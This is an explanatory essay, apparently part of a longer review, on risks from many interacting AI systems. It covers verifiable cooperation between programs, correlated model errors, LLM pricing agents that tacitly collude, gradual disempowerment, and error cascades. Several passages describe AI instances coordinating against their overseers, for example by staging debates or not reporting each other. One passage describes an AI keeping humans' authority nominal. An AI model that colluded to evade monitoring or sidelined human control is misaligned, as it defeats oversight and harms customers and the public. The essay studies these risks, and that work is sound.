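Kulveit warns of two opposite errors. One is to overrate an AI's coherence. A model's behaviour varies a great deal with its context, including what it infers about whoever it is talking to, so its answer to an artificial-sounding moral dilemma may be little evidence of what it would do elsewhere. People mostly keep the same identity and aims from one day to the next, so we may assume too readily that an AI that schemes in one test will scheme everywhere.

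The other error is to underestimate cooperation among instances. Many safety proposals treat AIs as players in a game and set them against each other. Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and trying to make your hands fence. A real fight is difficult because the brain moving one hand knows too much about what the other will do, but a staged fight is easy. Two copies of a model might similarly produce a convincing debate without either trying very hard to win.

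This kind of cooperation doesn't need a central plan. European colonists often acted without coordinating or consciously sharing a goal, yet their common assumptions and incentives led them to transform continents. Kulveit doesn't think coordination among AIs has to be sinister, since AIs with good values could coordinate to help people.

He advises checking whether an argument about safety still works under a different idea of what the individual is. For example, the claim that many AIs check each other may be true if each conversation is an individual but false if the model is. But we can't infer from the analogy how strongly instances will cooperate. They could come to act together by making agreements, sharing a flaw or goal from training, or predicting each other's choices.

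### Agreements that programs can verify

Agreements are useful only if each side expects the other to keep them. Game theorists study this problem with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 point instead of 2.

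Computer programs can secure cooperation in a way that people can't, because they can read each other's code. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a simple program, CliqueBot, that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two CliqueBots earn 2 points each, but CliqueBot will defect against a program that behaves identically if its code is formatted slightly differently. FairBot is more flexible, because it cooperates with any opponent that it can prove will cooperate with it.

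Two FairBots will cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, by which a formal system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. The statement that both FairBots cooperate meets this condition. If it has a proof, each FairBot can find that proof and will cooperate, which makes the statement true. The statement therefore has a proof, and both FairBots cooperate. A program that will defect can't take advantage of FairBot, because there is no proof that the program will cooperate.

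Nobody can yet prove such things about a large neural network. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* also notes that full transparency between agents is often unrealistic, although partial transparency is common. If AIs do learn to verify each other's intentions, people may find it hard to join their agreements, since people have no source code to show. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests, more optimistically, that AI assistants with readable code could help people make commitments to each other.

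Explicit agreement is probably the easiest of the three routes for people to notice, because AIs that negotiate have to exchange messages. Overseers with access to the channel can look for those messages.

### Shared flaws

AIs can also fail together without coordinating. In a correlated failure, several systems go wrong at once because they have something in common, such as the same model or training data.

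Suppose five AIs check a transaction, each fails in 10% of cases, and a bad transaction goes through only if all five fail. If the failures are independent, all five fail with probability 0.1^5, or once in 100,000 cases. If half of each AI's failures instead come from one shared cause that makes all five fail, they fail together in about 5% of cases, or 5,000 times as often.

| | Independent failures | Half from a shared cause |
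|---|---|---|
| One AI fails | 10% | 10% |
| At least three of five fail | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| All five fail | 0.001% | 5% |
| All ten fail, if there are ten | 0.00000001% | 5% |

Testing AIs one at a time can't show whether they fail independently or together, because each AI fails 10% of the time in both cases. Adding more AIs with the same weakness doesn't prevent these shared failures. Even if the shared cause accounted for only a tenth of each AI's failures, all five would fail together about 1% of the time.

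Existing language models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

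Some of this agreement may come from the questions. A tempting wrong answer attracts people as well as models, and a mistake in the answer key will make good models appear to make the same error. Agreeing more often than random choice would predict is therefore a fairly low bar. The overlap still matters when one model is used to catch another's errors. When Kim, Garg and colleagues had models grade each other, the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have made the same mistake.

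Kim, Garg and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 employers had chosen independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each employer used a model picked at random, around 20% received none. Employers want some of that gap, because good applicants should get more interviews than bad ones. But if one model underrates an applicant, the others probably will too.

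*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters' errors usually have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, though that range comes from other research with different questions. By the formula for effective team size in the previous section, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

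All these studies measure mistakes rather than goals. If training gave a model a harmful goal, its copies would presumably share it. Models from different companies might share it too, because their developers use much of the same text and similar training methods. But if two models both choose the wrong answer in a history quiz, that is only weak evidence that they share goals.

### Cooperation without communication

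Suppose you play the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of yourself in another room. Your copy will choose whatever you choose, so you can expect 2 points if you cooperate and 1 if you defect. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating because your choice is evidence about your copy's, whereas causal decision theory recommends defecting because you can't affect what your copy does. This disagreement used to matter little in practice because people never meet exact copies of themselves, but AI agents may do so every day.

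Evidential reasoning can also support cooperation between players who are merely similar. Suppose each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect, while a player who cooperates alone gets 0. Let b be the chance that the other player cooperates if you do, and assume the other player defects if you defect. Cooperating then earns 2b points on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when b is above 50%. If mutual cooperation is worth 5 points instead of 2, cooperating is better when b is above 20%.

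In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested whether models reason like this. They told nine models how similar the other player's decision-making was to their own, from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

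The models' written reasoning suggests they cooperated largely because they expected to earn more points themselves, which is what the theory predicts. But only two of the five models in one test treated the similarity score as mostly meaningless when it supposedly came from comparing coin tosses or die rolls. Cooperation also became much harder to achieve with three players, even though the same arithmetic gives a threshold of 50% in the three-player game Kundu and colleagues used.

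Nearly all the models defected when they had no information about similarity. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas unless some mechanism supports cooperation. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o cooperated 95% of the time, while o1, which reasons at length before answering, cooperated only 16% of the time. So we can't assume that AIs naturally side with each other, and more reasoning has sometimes made them less cooperative.

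That could change as models improve. Kundu and colleagues cite an Anthropic evaluation in which more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favourably. Developers also train models to split work among copies of themselves, which may reward instances for expecting one another's help. These habits might persist when a developer later uses one copy to check another.

Telling a model that it is playing with a copy of itself can make it more or less generous. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play a 20-round game in which each could put up to 10 points per round into a shared pot. They told some models, falsely, that the other player was the same model. This led GPT-4o to give 2.3 fewer points per round when both players had been told to prioritise the common good. Claude Sonnet 4 gave 3.9 more when it had been told to maximise its own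 payoff and its partner to prioritise the common good. Both effects were much smaller when Long and Teplica reworded the prompts and stopped asking the models for reasons. This sensitivity to prompting supports Kulveit's warning against inferring a stable character from a few test results.

Models are much more reliable at matching each other's answers. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 models to name things such as a city, a colour or a number. Some received no incentive, some had to match an unseen partner's answer, and others had to give a different answer from their partner's. The table shows the share of pairs that gave the same answer.

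| | Two people | Two copies of a model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The share of models that picked the number 1, an obvious choice, rose from 5.8% when they had no incentive to 78.8% when they needed to agree. In this respect, they coordinated as Kulveit predicted, by anticipating what others like them would say.

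Most of the agreement, though, existed before any reward. Telling a model that its partner was an exact copy raised matching by less than 2 percentage points. Copies coordinate mainly because they produce similar answers anyway, and less because they reason about being copies.

This makes copies poor at jobs that require them to spread out. Five inspectors who all look in the same place will miss problems elsewhere. Having models list many answers and then choose one at random can reduce the overlap. When Ballestero and colleagues tried this with lists of up to 100 answers, copies matched 12% of the time instead of 27%, but 12% is still three times the rate for people who were trying to differ.

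### Sellers who keep prices high

Cooperation between AIs can be bad for everyone else. Customers benefit when competing shops undercut each other. When the shops all keep prices high without any agreement, economists call it tacit collusion. Tacit collusion is a useful test of whether AIs will restrain one another, because each seller can gain in the short term by cutting its prices.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, set up markets with four AI sellers that could see one another's past prices but couldn't communicate. Each seller had instructions to maximise its own long-run profit. The models were the cheapest from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, and each market ran 20 times for 200 rounds. Fully competitive sellers would have charged 1.33, and a monopolist would have charged 2.05. In the table's profit column, 0% means competitive profits and 100% means monopoly profits.

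| Sellers | Extra profit | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

The GPT sellers made poor profits because their prices usually drifted so high that customers stopped buying, not because they were competing. Gemini and Claude settled on profitable high prices, and were even more successful at this when paired with each other than with their own copies. Collusion therefore didn't require the sellers to be copies of the same model.

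On average, mixing models made no statistically significant difference. The market with one seller of each kind had much lower prices, but that result was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. That market was also less stable, with prices still changing at the end of most runs.

High prices are hard to sustain when a seller can profit by undercutting the others. In Lee's market, a seller who cut its price to 1.50 while the others charged the monopoly price could raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per round, and its rivals' profits would fall to 0.08. In textbook accounts of tacit collusion, the fear of retaliation prevents this. But after the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude cut their own prices in response to only about one in five new undercuts. Prices seem to have stayed high at least partly because the sellers stopped changing them.

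*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that some kinds of difference between AI agents weaken collusion. Two sellers running DeepSeek-R1, both instructed to focus on the long term, charged 22% above the competitive price. This markup fell to 10% when one seller was instructed to focus only on the short term, and to 7% when one had less data about the other's past prices. But it stayed at 21% when a large model was paired with a smaller one, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

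The number of sellers also affected prices, which were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. But Lee's four Claude sellers charged over 40% more than the competitive price, so no particular number of AIs guarantees competition.

How companies deploy a model can matter as much as which model they choose. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of agent in *How language model agents reshape price competition*. The first kind saw the actual prices from recent rounds and set a new price each round. These agents could keep prices high when playing against each other. The second kind worked from summaries of past results and assigned probabilities to a range of prices, which it then used for many rounds. These agents moved towards competitive prices. An inspector who looked only at the underlying model would miss this difference.

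These experiments show that AIs can end up cooperating against outsiders without planning to. They provide much less evidence about a joint attempt to seize power. Pricing is a repeated game with a clear reward and small stakes in each round, so sellers can learn by trial and error what the others will do. AIs that wanted to overthrow their owners might have only one attempt, and each would have to act without knowing whether the others would join in. But they might only need to avoid reporting each other, which is easy to coordinate because it requires no action.

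### How many is many?

Safety depends on how many independent sources of failure there are, and that number varies with the type of failure. Suppose ten companies each run a thousand agents on the same model. If the danger is a power cut, there are as many sources of failure as there are separate power supplies. If the danger is a company giving its agents harmful instructions, there are ten. If training has given the model a harmful goal, there is only one, and the ten thousand agents offer little more protection than a single agent would.

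Names and brands are a poor guide to how many independent systems there are, because models from rival companies can make the same mistakes and two agents that run on one model can have opposing interests. A better method is to give all the systems the same difficult cases and measure how often they fail together. Such tests can only reveal shared weaknesses that the cases trigger, so a low rate of joint failure doesn't rule out a rare cause that would affect all the systems at once.

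Choosing the most accurate checker may also be a mistake if it tends to make the same errors as the AI it checks. Suppose an AI makes an error in 10% of cases. A very accurate checker that shares half of those errors will let through mistakes in 5% of cases. A weaker checker that misses one error in five, for unrelated reasons, will let through mistakes in only 2%. Some of the best checks may involve no AI. For instance, a bank's requirement that a person use a physical key to approve large transfers still holds when every model has the same flaw.

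## How competition among AI systems could displace human control without a culprit

The AI sellers that kept prices high in Lee's experiments were following instructions. Some researchers fear that something similar could happen to society as a whole, as companies and governments compete by handing more and more decisions to AIs that do roughly what their owners ask. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classifies this as a systemic risk. In such risks, no single AI has to behave badly, and responsibility is spread over too many people and systems for the usual ways of holding someone accountable to work.

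### The production web

The best-known story about losing control this way comes from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. It begins with software that analyzes a company's cash flow and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon let the software manage their staff directly, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies in construction, materials and utilities start trading with one another because they can agree on deals quickly. Other companies use robots to build almost anything. Together they form a "production web", a group of companies that can operate with no input from anyone outside it. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their human workers and given them generous retirement packages.

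People find the web hard to stop partly because it supplies them with many cheap goods. Its companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators lose the records they used to trace transactions. Antitrust law doesn't help because it is based on harm to consumers, who plainly aren't worse off. Even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the machines are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people agree that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, the facilities are well defended and everyone depends on them. The companies then gradually use up or ruin things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

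Critch retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate themselves and keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports on what the companies are doing. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either follow or lose influence.

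The reason, according to Critch, is that competition drives events no matter who takes each step. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. Whoever is at the front tends to choose the route, so the process doesn't depend on who leads, which makes it agent-agnostic. If you want to keep one friend away from the restaurant, it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than your friend's. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, adds that roles such as producer and consumer explain these processes better than the choices of particular firms do.

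Under competition, companies that automate grow and those that hold back shrink, so the economy returns to its course after any one company resists. Shutting down a dangerous firm or fixing its AI might therefore change only which firm takes the next step in automation. Critch still thinks it is worth giving each AI strong preferences against displacing people, but he would also reduce the competitive pressure. He acknowledges that competition doesn't always lower standards, and cites policy research on industries that had a "race to the top" or a "race to the middle".

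The story has a gap, because a company run by a well-aligned AI would also automate and trade quickly, but it could pay its profits to its shareholders and would surely tell them if the air was running out. Critch describes the companies' real objectives as opaque networks of parameters left over from early training, which sounds like ordinary misalignment.

Competition could displace human control even if every AI obeys its owners. A company's board might meet every week with its automated chief executive to check that it is still doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, and its rivals have stopped holding them. The AI warns the board that with fewer meetings it will make more choices they would regret, but they tell it to go ahead anyway. Each board would prefer that every company kept its meetings, but a company that was the only one to do so would fall behind. This has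 the structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument from companies to the economy, culture and the state. Kulveit and colleagues observe that these systems mostly give people what they want. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But the systems also need people to function, and Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate how much this keeps them serving people, because we have never seen that need disappear.

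American consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century. The economy is therefore largely people making things for other people, who can pay because they also work. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, people lose their wages and much of their influence over what gets made. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so people might enjoy the early stages and see little reason to object.

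Governments also rely on their citizens for taxes and to serve as soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. Even a dictator has to keep the security forces reasonably happy. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI for policing would need much less from its population, and could predict and break up protests more easily.

Culture depends on people to carry it, so a custom or ideology that destroys its community usually disappears too, which limits how harmful it can become. AI weakens this limit because it can create and spread ideas itself. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

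Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy institution won't necessarily correct an unhealthy one, because influence between institutions can just as easily do harm. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money to shape both laws and public attitudes. Even a sensible correction may move the problem somewhere else. Suppose AI eliminates most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to give everyone an income. This prevents poverty, but it leaves people dependent on a government that no longer relies on their taxes.

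The milder possible outcome is what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people are rich and comfortable but have a shrinking share of influence over the future. The more severe one is absolute disempowerment, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even though entertainment is nearly free.

The argument depends on four claims:

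1. Institutions serve people largely because they need people.
2. AI will be able to do nearly all of people's work better or more cheaply.
3. Competition will push companies and governments to replace people with AI and to supervise it less.
4. Votes, property rights and other legal powers will lose their force once institutions no longer need the people who hold them.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about legal powers. If that claim is false, people could lose every job and still direct the machines through their shares and votes. If it is true, aligning each AI with its owner's instructions won't be enough to keep people in control, because owners will lose the power their position gives them.

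### Would owners and voters really lose?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that at least some people would keep their power. If AIs don't earn wages, their owners receive all the income from their work. If AIs do earn wages, competition from new copies might drive those wages down to the cost of running a copy, or governments could tax most of the money away. The likely result is a small group of very powerful owners and officials. The essay's guess is that everyone being disempowered despite alignment being solved is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

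This isn't very comforting for people who own little. But whether owners keep control matters for policy, because spreading ownership more widely would help a great deal if they do and much less if they don't. Spreading ownership is also harder than it sounds. A commenter under the essay noted in 2025 that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their AI advisers might be. Rules meant to protect small investors were part of the reason.

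Kulveit replied under the same essay that both property and taxation depend on the state to enforce them, so this defence relies even more on the state. He also thinks that people can keep formal power after losing real influence. Britain, for example, still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends them. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and another of the paper's co-authors, gave a similar example in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the wealth it created.

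The history of the monarchy fits the theory less neatly than this suggests. Another commenter under the essay pointed out that Parliament's supporters fought and beheaded Charles I, and that their successors overthrew James II. If people with legal power usually give it up only under threat of force, their displacement by AI might look more like an ordinary takeover than a slow drift. Duvenaud admitted in the interview that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans couldn't keep a small share of the income forever. He expects the danger to come after the machine economy has grown so much that land or energy becomes scarce and keeping people alive looks extravagant.

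Another objection is that aligned AIs would tell their owners what was coming. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, their leaders deal with each other repeatedly, and truthful AI advisers could help them reach an agreement. This seems a strong reply to any version of the story in which nobody notices the problem, but it is weaker against the version in which directors hear the warning at board meetings and ignore it. The advice might also be poor. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers the possibility that people prefer AIs that flatter them, and that companies avoid selling AIs that would make their own products look bad. The essay calls this more convincing than expected, but still concludes that companies would have strong reasons to want the truth for themselves.

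The share of wealth that stays under human control depends on how much human oversight costs. Suppose two groups of companies start with equal wealth, and the group that leaves every decision to AI grows by 20% a year. If human oversight slows the other group's growth to 19%, that group will still hold about 40% of the combined wealth after 50 years. If oversight slows it to 10%, the group's share will fall to about 1%, although it will be more than 100 times richer than when it began. If oversight instead costs the group 10% of its wealth once and doesn't slow its growth, its share will stay at about 47%.

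Oversight is therefore much more dangerous to a competitor if it slows every decision than if it is a one-off expense. Requiring a person to approve each transaction would be very slow. Letting people set the goals and review the results once a year might put the competitor at almost no disadvantage, provided those people can still understand what they are reviewing.

Competition has also done a lot of good for ordinary people, which may seem to count against this argument. Duvenaud answers that countries gained from educating and freeing their citizens because this gave them better armies and more productive economies. As he told an interviewer, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." On this view, the same competitive pressure could work against people once they are no longer needed. This explanation probably understates the role of moral and political movements, which sometimes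 won rights for people whom their governments had little need to please.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that these scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protest, organised resistance and sudden changes in public opinion. Jedlička is right that it would be historically unusual for a society to slide towards disaster without serious conflict. But many forms of resistance work because institutions need people, and a strike has little effect on an employer that no longer needs workers. Resistance therefore has the best chance early on, when the model of rising wages suggests that many people will be satisfied.

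Some people doubt that the outcome would be bad. Matthew Barnett, in a comment on the paper, noted that the aristocracy lost relative power as economies grew, and that few people now regret it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and suggests that it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to AIs that are wiser and better motivated than we are. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might live well in the milder scenario, but they consider permanently losing the ability to choose a tragedy in itself. The disagreement is easier to settle if people can take the decisions back, because they could then try the arrangement and judge it by the results.

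### Evidence so far

Nobody has measured gradual disempowerment as a whole, and the evidence on its separate claims is mostly indirect. American workers' share of income held steady through a century of automation, which is, if anything, evidence against an early start to disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move into more complex work, whereas AI may compete for the complex work as well. We can't determine from the historical data whether they are right.

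Countries that live on oil money, which political scientists call rentier states, are the closest existing test of whether governments neglect people they don't need. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI by the number of tokens it processes, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens are fairly well off but have little say in government. Their situation looks more like relative disempowerment. Norway also grew rich from oil but remained a democracy, perhaps because its democratic institutions were already well established. Oil states still need human officials and soldiers, so they can't show what would happen under a government that needed neither.

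A few studies look at AI directly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) searched real-life use of language models for cases in which relying on a model left people with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements that weren't authentically their own. It distinguishes this from deferring to a model, which may be sensible. The link to institutions is a conjecture. If teams of people and AIs outcompete people working alone but produce work that reflects human values less well, more and more important work could shift to those teams. A study of individual conversations can't show whether this is happening in companies or governments.

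Some evidence suggests that competition will reward people for using the strongest AI they can get. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites preliminary experiments in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. These results support the claim that companies will feel pressure to adopt better AI, but they don't show that companies have to stop supervising it.

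Humans may lose control even without competition among AI systems. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI with the goal of promoting human welfare could rationally choose to leave people with formal authority but no real power, because their ability to overrule it gets in the way of any goal. The result is theoretical, but if it is correct, giving one trusted AI control of everything would not be a safe way to avoid that competition.

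Kulveit and colleagues suggest several measurements that would make the debate less speculative. Economists could track AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, and how much money AIs spend without supervision. Companies could report what fraction of their major decisions are made mostly by AIs. For governments, one measure would be whether elections and public consultations still change policy.

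### Rules for markets of agents

The proposed remedies try to shape how AI systems compete as well as the systems themselves. Tomašev and colleagues expect AI agents to form their own economy, buying services from each other faster than people can follow. They call it a sandbox economy, and they most want to control its permeability, meaning how easily events inside it affect the human economy and vice versa. A sealed market would be useless, because the agents have to produce something that people want. But agents could trade in their own currency, which people could exchange for ordinary money only under supervision. A sudden crash among the agents would then be less likely to spread to the human economy.

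In *Distributional AGI Safety*, which presents the patchwork AGI hypothesis, Tomašev and colleagues propose such a market as the first of four layers of defence. Agents in the market would get outside information only through approved gateways, and a person would check their code, payments and messages before these affected the real world. The other layers are safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole network, and regulation. As with the AI checkers in the previous section, the layers can make up for each other's failures only if they tend to fail for different reasons.

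In the market, a reputation system would record how agents had behaved, so that they would gain more from a good reputation than from a single deception. Agents would need registration and credentials, or a dishonest one could return under a new name. Tomašev and colleagues also propose giving every user the same amount of agent currency to spend at auctions for computing power and other shared resources. An auction would be fair if no user preferred what another user got, including any unspent currency. The equal allotment could preserve some of the buying power that people now get from wages. But a better agent might still bid more cleverly, and people without agents would be left out unless someone made separate arrangements for them.

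Liability is hard to assign when hundreds of agents have each contributed a little to a harm, a difficulty Tomašev and colleagues call the "problem of many hands". *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes legal entities called A-corps that could be held responsible for what AI agents do. Critics may worry that A-corps would help AIs take over more of the economy. The paper responds that the profits from automation have to go somewhere, and that other kinds of disempowerment should be prevented through politics.

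Of these rules, reputation and liability work well against agents that cheat or cause obvious damage. They work less well in the production web, where companies keep their promises and sell excellent goods at low prices. These companies would have spotless reputations, and nobody could point to an injury worth suing over until very late. The rules most relevant to gradual disempowerment keep people involved, for example by requiring human approval at the market's borders, but they also cause the most delay.

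That gives companies and countries a reason to stay outside. Tomašev and colleagues say that no single actor controls how permeable an agent economy is, so closing its borders requires collective action. Kulveit and colleagues face the same difficulty with their proposals, which include taxes on AI revenue and limits on what AIs may own. If only some countries adopt such limits, the most powerful economies could end up being those where people have the least influence. They therefore regard the limits as stopgaps and also want to develop AI delegates that represent people's interests while staying competitive.

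Countries that adopt the rules could refuse to trade with those that don't, much as they already refuse to import products that fail safety standards. An agent that can't reach customers, banks or courts in the adopting countries would lose much of the benefit of moving faster. This would work best if the large economies joined early, while companies outside the rules still needed human customers.

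## How errors and escalation spread among interacting agents

Critch's production web would take years to displace people, but programs that react to one another can cause serious damage in minutes, even if each works as its designers intended. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives a harmless example from 2011, when two simple pricing programs on Amazon raised the price of a biology textbook to $24 million because each kept adjusting its price to the other's.

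Suppose one pricing program always charges 1% less than its rival, and the rival always charges 25% more than the first. Each rule is sensible by itself, but together they multiply the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, in every round, so a $50 book will cost more than $24 million after 62 rounds. Testing either program alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

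Hammond and colleagues sort failures among AI agents by the agents' goals and by whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but fail to work together. In conflict, their goals partly differ, and they miss an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none. In collusion, they cooperate when people want them to compete, like the AI sellers that kept prices high.

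Competent agents can still fail to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues trained one GPT-3.5 model on American rules for letting an emergency vehicle pass and another on Indian rules, so the American driver pulled over to the right and the Indian driver to the left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, whereas models without this training failed in only two.

One example of conflict comes from GovSim, a test in which groups of models shared a resource such as a lake full of fish. Even the best of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. When one agent starts to take too much in games like this, others often respond by taking more.

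Hammond and colleagues also list seven conditions that make these failures more likely. Agents may have private information or be unable to make promises that others can trust. Competition may favour aggressive agents, a group may develop goals that none of its members has, and attackers may exploit the connections between agents. The other two conditions matter most for fast failures. They are network effects, in which a small change to a few agents or connections changes how the whole network behaves, and destabilising dynamics, in which agents keep adapting to each other without reaching a stable state.

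### When an error keeps spreading

Small errors can add up as agents pass work along. Hammond and colleagues took 100 BuzzFeed news articles and had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, such as a humorous style or one for teenagers, and answered the questions from the latest version. Its accuracy fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

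That is a loss of about 6% of the remaining correct answers per rewrite, which an editor who checked only one rewrite might accept. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones would presumably do better. The test also can't show whether a rewrite misstated a fact or left it out.

An agent in a network may pass its errors to many others, rather than to only one as in a chain. Suppose that each error reaches 8 agents and that each of them repeats it with probability 0.1. One error then causes 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 further errors on average, those cause 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 more, and so on. The cascade ends after an average of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 errors, including the first. If the probability rises to 0.15, each error causes 1.2 others on average and the cascade can keep growing.

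| Agents each error reaches | Chance that each repeats it | Further errors per error | Average size of the cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.96 | 25 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 1.2 | Can keep growing |
| 12 | 0.10 | 1.2 | Can keep growing |

A network can therefore become dangerous because its agents trust each other slightly more or because each has a few more contacts. Hammond and colleagues call such sudden changes phase transitions. They suggest one could happen by accident if a developer's update connected many agents, or more gradually as AI made it cheaper for sellers to deal with many more buyers.

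Operators may find it hard to tell from experience that a network has crossed the threshold. Even when each error causes 1.2 others on average, about 65% of cascades die out by chance while still small. About a quarter of the time, the first three cascades would all die out, and the operators might conclude that the network was safe.

The cascades that survive can grow very quickly. If each error leads to an average of 1.2 more, the 20th round adds about 38 new errors on average and the 50th adds about 9,000. People who passed errors on once a day would have about seven weeks to notice before the 50th round, while agents that exchange messages every second would reach it in less than a minute.

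In real networks, errors spread more slowly once they start to reach agents that have already seen them, and some agents may check what they receive. But the average chance that an agent repeats an error can make a network look safer than it is, particularly if its agents are copies of one model. Suppose all the copies repeat the same one error in ten and reject the other nine. The average is still 0.1, but that one error will spread to every agent it can reach.

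Attackers can also design a message to spread. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which one doctored image spread harmful instructions through a simulated network of up to a million agents during their routine exchanges. The number of steps needed to infect the network grew with the logarithm of its size, so a network twice as large took only slightly longer.

### The flash crash

On May 6, 2010, the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, in what is now known as the flash crash. According to a joint report by two American market regulators later that year, the market was already falling when a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to a major share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company's program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

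High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. Each program followed its instructions, but together they turned a large sale into a collapse. Later research cited by Hammond and colleagues concluded that the high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market.

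At about 2:45 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. This broke the loop before people would have had time to meet and discuss a response. Buyers came back, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed.

But the pause covered only the futures. Many individual shares kept falling, and a few traded for a cent before prices returned to normal. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. Nobody can cancel a missile strike after it happens, so the quick recovery in 2010 is only limited reassurance about faster AI systems in other fields.

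### Rival systems in a crisis

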